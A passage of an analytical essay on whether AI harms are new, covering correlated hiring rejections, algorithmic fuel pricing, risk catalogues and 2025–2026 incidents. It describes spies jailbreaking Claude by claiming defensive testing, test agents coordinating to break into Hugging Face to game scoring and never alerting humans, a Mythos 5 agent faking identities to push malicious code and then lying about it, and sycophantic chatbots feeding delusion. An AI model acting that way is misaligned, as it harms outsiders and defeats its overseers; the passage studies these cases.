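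In both cases, she can expect two wrongful rejections. An auditor who examined the employers one at a time would find that each wrongly rejected 20% of good candidates, and could not tell the two cases apart. The same problem arose with the driverless cars that all stopped at once.

Even a small overlap between employers matters. Suppose that the ten employers rely on a shared judgement in only a tenth of cases and decide independently in the rest. The chance that all of them reject her is then

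0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.02

which is one in fifty, or nearly 200,000 times the chance with fully independent employers. This also means that one in ten million is too favourable a picture of hiring before AI. Human managers read the same CV and share many prejudices, so their mistakes were never independent. But they did differ. Bone and colleagues cite a large study of American employers by Patrick Kline and others, which found that discrimination against Black applicants varied a great deal between firms. That variation gave a rejected applicant some reason to try elsewhere.

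Bone and colleagues measured how much of this variation might be lost. They counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually chose the other person. If each model had tossed a coin, about 1% of candidates (11/1,024) would have been excluded. The actual share was 5.6% with models that had only been pre-trained and 17.3% with post-trained models.

Most of the increase came from closer agreement about qualifications, so many of the excluded candidates may have been the weaker of the two. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of candidates over 40 and 14.5% of those under 40. Qualifications cannot explain this difference, because the researchers gave the same profiles different graduation years.

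These percentages are not estimates for real hiring, because the profiles were short and invented, and the results depended heavily on how the researchers asked the question. When they asked the models to rate one candidate at a time from 1 to 10, exclusion rates across groups ranged from 47% to 55% with post-trained models and stayed below 1% with the earlier versions. With both methods, post-training increased exclusion and older candidates fared worse.

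### How often models make the same mistake

Employers could protect applicants by buying models from different companies if those models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

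On one leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% from guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies and with different designs. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

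Some of this agreement may arise because exam questions often include one especially tempting wrong answer, which two students who have never met might both choose. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, so it cannot separate such cases from mistakes that models share because of their training. Knowing the cause would help someone trying to fix the models, though it makes no difference to an applicant whom they all reject.

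The researchers also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms had chosen at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank real CVs, about 20% got none. If all the firms had used a single model, the figure would have been 75%, since every firm would have interviewed the same people. Some of the applicants without interviews were probably unsuitable, and human recruiters would agree about some applicants too, so without a figure for human recruiters it is hard to say how much of the 20% is due to AI.

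Sharing a model also had a benefit in the simulation. In a second version, each firm could hire only one person, so sharing did not reduce the number of jobs. The same favoured applicants received offers from many firms and could choose among them, and the people hired ended up in jobs they liked better.

Sharing a model hurt applicants who kept trying. When firms judged applicants independently, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one. When all the firms used the same model, that person was only about twice as likely. A shared model is fairer to people who lack the time to apply widely, but much worse for someone it has misjudged.

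Shared rejection can therefore count as a new harm by the safeguards test, because applying elsewhere protects people less when employers' models reject the same applicants. Firms have little reason to solve this problem themselves, because in the simulation they hired the best applicants when they all used the latest and most accurate models. New York City requires companies to audit hiring algorithms, but checking each algorithm separately would miss the problem. Bone and colleagues propose that regulators also measure how closely different firms' biases match.

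### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Pricing programs react to one another because one seller's best price depends on what its rivals charge, whereas hiring models can shut someone out without reacting to one another. Pricing software suits petrol stations because they often change their prices several times a day. According to Harrington (2024), the data analytics company a2i Systems developed a pricing program that many German stations adopted.

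Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol prices after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes came around 2017.

A station might also have bought the software because competition in its area was already changing, so simply comparing stations with and without it could have been misleading. The researchers therefore used adoption at the level of a brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt, because a chain that introduces software across the country is probably not responding to conditions on one street.

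The researchers found that the software increased margins (the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays), but only at stations with local competitors. Where two or three stations shared a market, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. If the software had merely helped stations judge what customers would pay, a station with no competitors should have benefited as well, and so should the first of two rivals to adopt it. More likely, the software weakened competition between stations, although Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, write more cautiously that adoption "may have softened competition".

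Price data cannot reveal whether the owners also talked to each other. But they did not need to, as a simple example shows. Suppose that two stations both charge a high price. If one cuts its price, it takes customers from the other and earns an extra €50 an hour until its rival responds. Then both charge the low price, and each earns €20 an hour less than before for the rest of a 12-hour day. If the rival takes t hours to respond, the station that cut its price gains

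50t − 20(12 − t) = 70t − 240

The station earns an extra €110 from the price cut if its rival takes five hours to notice, but loses €170 if the rival uses software that responds within an hour. If each station expects the other to respond in less than about 3.4 hours, both do better to keep their prices high, even if they never communicate.

Programs can also learn to behave this way by themselves. In computer simulations that Emilio Calvano and colleagues published in 2020, simple learning programs set prices to maximize profit in a market with rivals. They learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish any program that cut its price, although they could not communicate. It is less clear that the programs in Germany learned this by themselves, because a company that sells software to competing stations might have designed it to avoid price wars. In that case, the aim would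 have come from a person.

Collusion without communication is mostly an old harm, since customers overpay as they do when people fix prices. The method is partly old too. Fuel station owners have long watched the sign across the road and kept their own prices up without discussing it, which economists call tacit collusion. Faster responses to rivals' prices make this work in markets where slower sellers would have undercut each other, so the harm is at least amplified.

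If a program learned to collude and nobody intended it to, the harm is new in where its aim came from. Samuel would probably have called collusion a subsidiary intention, because the owner did want profit. But an owner can want profit without wanting to collude, and many would refuse if someone proposed it.

Competition law is a weak safeguard here because it mainly forbids agreements, and investigators look for meetings and messages that prove them. Tacit collusion between people escaped the law for the same reason, but it was difficult to keep up. The gap could matter much more if software makes such collusion easy.

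### Counting risks and counting incidents

Each of these studies examines one kind of harm in detail. Catalogues of AI risks cover far more kinds and sometimes sort the risks by cause, which seems a quick way to find out whether most AI harm comes from people or machines.

The best-known risk catalogue is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues first published in 2024. They collected 777 risks from 43 existing documents and recorded whether a decision or action by a human or by an AI system caused each one. They also recorded whether the outcome was intentional, meaning an expected result of pursuing a goal, and whether the risk arose before or after the system's release. In that first version, they attributed 51% of the risks to AI systems, 34% to humans, and the rest to something else or to no clear cause. About as many risks were unintentional (37%) as intentional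 (35%).

These figures describe what people have written about, so they do not show that AI systems cause half of all AI harm. A risk that appears in thirty documents can produce thirty entries even if it has never harmed anyone, while a common harm that interests few researchers may produce only one. If more people start writing about rogue AI, the share of risks attributed to AI systems could rise even if those systems cause no more harm than before.

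The coding also depends on how a document describes a risk. "The software underestimates the needs of Black patients" and "developers chose a misleading target" both describe the hospital software, but the first makes an AI system the cause and the second makes humans the cause. Attributing a risk to an AI system also does not show where the system's aim came from. A model that rejects older applicants because it learned to imitate prejudiced managers could count as an AI cause, although the prejudice is inherited. The shares therefore do not test premise (1), that AI systems get their aims and habits from people.

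Records of incidents avoid part of this problem, because something has to happen before anyone can report it. But they count only what people notice and report:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share that people report

As an invented example, suppose hiring models unfairly reject 10,000 people and newspapers report one case, while chatbots insult 20 customers and newspapers report ten. A record based on these reports would contain ten times as many insults as unfair rejections, although the rejections were 500 times as common. The reported share is probably low for many harms. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) notes that without laws or standards on reporting, companies have little incentive to admit problems that could damage their reputation or expose them to lawsuits, and that the public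 often fails to report harms too.

A count of incidents also doesn't show how many people each one affected. The hospital software might appear as a single incident, just like one rude chatbot, even though it affected a great many patients. Turning a count into a rate would also require knowing how often people use each system. Waymo publishes the miles its cars drive, but few companies say how many job applications their models reject.

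A record of incidents is more useful for finding out what kinds of harm have occurred. Abercrombie and colleagues used more than 1,500 incidents and issues from the public AIAAIC Repository to develop a classification with nine main categories and 69 subcategories. More than 25 volunteers classified incidents separately, compared their answers, and revised the definitions where they disagreed. The categories describe what happened to people and communities, so they are more directly relevant to the injury test than the MIT coding is.

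Abercrombie and colleagues mostly give examples of familiar injuries, such as wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error, the use of artists' work without their consent, and the deception of voters. This is some evidence that AI rarely causes a new kind of injury. But people may be more likely to report harms that they already know how to recognise. If ten employers use the same model and it rejects a man each time, he sees ten ordinary rejections and has no reason to report anything unusual. The volunteers also deliberately concentrated on documented and near-term harms, so their classification cannot show whether AI will cause unfamiliar harms later.

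Classifications drawn from research have a different weakness. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 publications and sorted the harms into five groups:

- **Representational:** for example, a system reinforces demeaning stereotypes.
- **Allocative:** a system distributes jobs, loans or other resources unfairly.
- **Quality of service:** a system works less well for some groups than for others.
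- **Interpersonal:** for example, technology helps someone to stalk or harass another person.
- **Societal:** for example, misinformation spreads through a community.

The first two were bound to be prominent because the researchers' search terms included "representational harm" and "allocative harm", which they chose because these terms already dominated the field. The researchers warn that any classification can draw attention to some problems at the expense of others. For example, an auditor using this list would probably file shared rejection under allocative harm, alongside ordinary discrimination, and might then check each employer separately.

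## Incidents from 2025 and 2026 compared with human wrongdoing

Catalogues of incidents seldom record who had the harmful aim first, but a detailed investigation of a single incident can sometimes establish this. Investigators have published detailed accounts of a spying campaign, a break-in by AI agents at another company, and an attempt to deceive a volunteer programmer. Most of the evidence comes from the organisations whose own models or tests were involved. Doctors and courts have examined a different kind of case, in which people became deluded or suicidal during long conversations with a chatbot.

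### Spies who used Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its Claude models, which it described two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It blamed a group working for the Chinese state, which it labelled GTG-1002, and had "high confidence" in this attribution, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). The group had tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

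People chose the targets and wanted the secrets. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude then did 80 to 90% of the work, while people mainly approved the important steps. Claude's training should have made it refuse. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, says the spies got round this by leading Claude to believe it was doing defensive testing for a cybersecurity firm.

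Governments have stolen secrets through computer networks for decades, and people have tricked innocent helpers for even longer. A burglar can tell a locksmith that he has lost his keys, and the locksmith will open the door without intending to help a burglar. Claude did more than the locksmith, because it also searched the networks once they were open.

If people do a share h of the work, and their time is what limits the group, the same staff can attack

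1/h

times as many organisations as before. With Claude doing 80% of the work, that is five times as many, and with 90% it is ten times. But the estimate depends on what the percentage counts. If it counts separate steps, then choosing which ministry to attack weighs no more than reading one stolen file.

There are other reasons to doubt that Claude multiplied the group's efforts this much. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results. Some security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces other organisations would need to look for the same attackers. Without those traces, outsiders could not check much of the account. Anthropic also sells Claude, so it may have had a reason to overstate the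 model's abilities, although few companies would want to publicise that their product had been used to spy for a foreign government.

These doubts are about how much Claude did. Nobody disputes that the aim was human. It entered through the conditions of use, as when a fraudster directs an honest assistant, so the campaign is a fairly clear case of amplified harm, though how much Claude amplified it is uncertain.

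### Seven hundred agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person chose the target. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could attack software before deciding what safeguards they needed. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. It had left out some of the protections it gives its customers.

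According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had solved 198 of these tasks, some of which may be impossible. On July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible task found a place where it could leave notes for other agents and asked for help there. Others replied, and the place became a message board. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

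OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own commands on its servers and obtained passwords and some private data. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

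The agents organised themselves quickly. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of them on to other agents. Agents used words such as "hold" and "veto" to avoid spoiling one another's work. After one accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had written them. But one agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived.

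### Why they did it

Soon after the attack, the usual explanation was that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was finding out what it could do, as Fortune (2026) reported in July.

METR came to a different view after reading the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes for itself before it acts. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could already produce the right answers. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. They looked for details of the scoring, hoping to make it appear that they had got the answers by using that flaw.

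METR used AI to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Passwords and other resources to share | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
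| Helping the other agents | 21 |

The scoring program was the main reason for about 60 of them, and solutions or records were the main reason for about 30. METR did not have time to check these categories closely, and OpenAI calls looking up solutions a primary cause of the incident. But OpenAI also reports that many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the right flag, which is hard to explain if they were only looking for answers.

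The attack was also pointless. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed at once by submitting the flags they already had.

The agents' plan resembles human cheating much more than their final purpose does. A pupil who has stolen the answers to a mathematics exam might break into the school again to find out how many marks depend on showing the working. But he wants the marks for something, such as a place at university or peace at home. The agents' runs ended when they submitted their answers, and neither investigation describes anything they hoped to gain afterwards. Getting a pass was what their training had rewarded.

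Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the group learn how the scoring worked. They volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks. Other agents looked for candidates with little time left and pressured those that hesitated. One agent still had a very large budget but believed that the scoring program would reject it anyway for having seen the flag too early. It wrote, "Sacrifice rational." People also sacrifice themselves for others, but rarely to help a group of recent acquaintances score better on a test.

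### Where the behaviour came from

OpenAI's technical report traces much of this behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original, submitted the copy and earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, as did serious cases of agents sharing data without permission. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised sharing began when it trained its models to work in teams using an approved tool.

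This is reward hacking, and it fits the experiments in which models learned to cheat from the reward alone. But the evidence here is weaker, because OpenAI has not reported training the same model without these rewards to see whether it would still have attacked anyone. Human writing must also have contributed, since the agents knew how people break into computers and how teams divide up work, and they could have learned both from text.

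The agents also made excuses that people make. One noted that the attack was outside its task, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. When one agent suggested emailing a real researcher to ask for data, another vetoed the idea as manipulative. METR found that such concerns rarely changed what the agents did.

No agent told a human being. This bears on the argument, which a commenter on Carlsmith's essay made, that a plotting AI would have to share its plans with others that might report it. Suppose that 700 people join a conspiracy and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is

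0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009

or about one in 1,100. METR's search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that had even considered alerting someone. Some wrote that it was not their task, others that they had no way to do it, though they did not look for one. The calculation fails for these agents because nearly all of them were copies of one model, and a habit of keeping quiet would be common to all the copies.

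Human conspiracies also recruit slowly, since each new member has to be trusted. In this incident, over 90% of the agents that had been active on the board for some hours joined the attack soon after it began. This rapid recruitment and the source of the aim seem to be the features of the incident with the least human precedent.

Hugging Face suffered an ordinary kind of harm, and most of the safeguards that failed were ordinary too. OpenAI's technical report says the agents behaved much like human attackers, and that standard defences, such as giving each program as few permissions as possible, remain vital. It also warns companies to stop assuming that attackers have limited attention and struggle to coordinate. As is common in industrial accidents, people at OpenAI had warnings. An internal team saw agents using an earlier message board in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised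 an alarm about the agents' activity, and the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test.

### How far to trust the investigation

OpenAI chose the dates that the outside researchers could examine, though it agreed the list of questions with them. It could also remove anything from their report that was not already public. METR says any removal important to its conclusions is noted in the report, and that OpenAI twice invited the researchers back to see more data. One reader, commenting on a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, nevertheless criticises OpenAI for taking credit for an independent inquiry on such restrictive terms. The reader wants investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash.

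The researchers had only six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long or close to it, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. The researchers did not catch it lying, but said they could not rule that out. A detective would have a similar problem if a suspect's twin summarised the evidence.

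OpenAI later measured how readily a model would break into other systems during ExploitGym, and found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software that customers' versions use. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often ChatGPT would do such a thing, but better evidence about the models that companies test internally, often before anyone outside knows they exist.

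It is also unclear how typical the incident was. METR had already urged AI companies to keep systematic records of such events and to let independent researchers study how the agents' motives arose, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Without those records, the public mostly hears about incidents that affect another company.

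### Fake identities in a government test

Two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its tests had been targeting real people. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the test, a security challenge on simulated computer networks, 122 times across seven models. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the real internet that went beyond the test. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

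In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a free software project used by the public. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. It invented several people and used them to press one maintainer to approve its change. A member of the public then pointed out that the code was malicious. According to The Record, the agent rewrote the history of its changes, claimed that it had included the code by accident, and arranged more fake endorsements, timed to look independent. A human reviewer caught the change, so it was never approved, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

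People have done almost the same thing. In 2024 a programmer discovered a hidden back door in XZ Utils, a widely used program for compressing files. Someone calling himself Jia Tan had spent more than two years gaining the maintainer's trust, while other accounts, probably also fake, complained about slow progress and urged the maintainer to accept help. AISI's agents, by comparison, were active for only four days. Mythos 5 could have learned the method from the many articles about XZ Utils, though nobody has tested whether it did.

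The aim is harder to trace to a person. Whoever was behind Jia Tan wanted a way into other people's computers, whereas AISI wanted its agents to solve a puzzle and nobody told them to deceive anyone. The incident is a real counterpart of the imaginary charity whose fundraising agent works out a fraud by itself. AISI's staff did make mistakes in some of the instructions, which led the agent to believe that it could not solve the puzzle within the rules. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had everything they needed. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

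A human security tester hired to check the locks on one building would not need to be told to leave the neighbours alone. If he tricked them anyway, his employer could ask what he had been thinking. AISI can partly examine the agent's thinking by reading its reasoning, but the findings so far are unclear. The programmer Simon Willison quotes AISI's technical paper as saying that it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. If the agent took the maintainer for part of the puzzle, its deception was more like bluffing at cards than swindling someone. Summerfield and his colleagues at AISI had made a similar point about role-play in the blackmail experiments. This time, however, the maintainer was a real person, and the deception would have worked on him in the same way whatever the agent believed.

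In AISI's figures, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). These percentages are not reliable rates because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A single unusual run could therefore have led to several others. AISI says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour would be elsewhere.

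This case is clearly new on only one of the four tests of novelty, the source of the aim. Existing safeguards worked, since the reviewer was suspicious and the member of the public opened the code in an isolated environment. AISI adds that the agents narrowly failed in several cases, and that people's vigilance stopped them rather than any technical barrier. The volunteers who maintain free software are often short of time, and one agent can invent colleagues much faster than the volunteers can check them.

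AISI's case suggests that the responsibility gap may be narrower than Matthias feared. AISI did not foresee the deception, but it chose to allow internet access without live monitoring, and it has accepted that it should have reconsidered that choice as models improved.

### Delusion and self-harm after long conversations

In all of these cases an agent acted on computers or on strangers, but a chatbot can also contribute to harm just by talking to its user. In a 2025 case report, the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot, which told her she was not crazy. She recovered after treatment in hospital.

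Her doctors could read the conversations, so there is good evidence that the chatbot encouraged her belief. The evidence that it made her ill is weaker. She had also gone without sleep and was taking prescribed stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis. Becoming psychotic may also lead someone to spend more time with a chatbot, so the long conversations may have been partly a symptom.

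In 1877 the French doctors Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret described *folie à deux* (madness shared by two), in which one person draws another into a delusion. It typically affects people who live closely together and see few others, and doctors traditionally begin by separating them. Dohnány and colleagues argue that chatbots and vulnerable users can reinforce each other's beliefs, and they compare this to *folie à deux*.

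The comparison is useful, but the roles are different. In the classic case, one person firmly holds the delusion and the other gradually accepts it. With a chatbot, the user usually supplies the delusion, and the chatbot agrees and adds detail. A closer precedent for the woman's case might be a medium who tells a grieving sister that her brother is in the room. The medium also says what her client hopes to hear, but she knows what she is doing, charges for it, and eventually wants to stop.

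Chatbots are probably agreeable partly because people tend to give better ratings to answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering, and said that it had relied too much on users' short-term feedback. Raters who wanted pleasant answers and a company that wanted satisfied customers could contribute to a sick woman losing touch with reality without intending it.

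Some people argue that a constantly agreeable conversation partner is something new. Flatterers have long existed, as have people who believe a television is sending them messages. But a television does not reply, and even a devoted friend gets tired, becomes alarmed, or tells a relative. These limits act as a safeguard, although nobody designed them. If a chatbot removes them, the harm is new by the safeguards test, even though the illness is old. How often this happens is a separate question.

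The largest prevalence figures come from OpenAI. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.07% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With roughly 800 million weekly users, that is

800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000

people in the first group and 1.2 million in the second. These are a company's estimates about its own product. They also count people who showed signs of distress, whatever the cause, so they cannot show how many of those people ChatGPT had harmed or helped.

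Lawsuits have made some conversations with chatbots public, but courts have so far said little about whether the chatbots caused harm. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused his death. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in California. They say ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT repeatedly directed him towards help.

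The conversations in such cases can be strong evidence of what a chatbot did to one person, but they are poor evidence of its overall effect, because families sue after a death and doctors write up unusual patients. About 9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. If ChatGPT's users were typical, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. A 1% change in that number would mean 720 more or fewer deaths. No one could tell from court records whether the chatbot had raised or lowered the number, because those records do not include the people whom a chatbot persuaded to call a friend.
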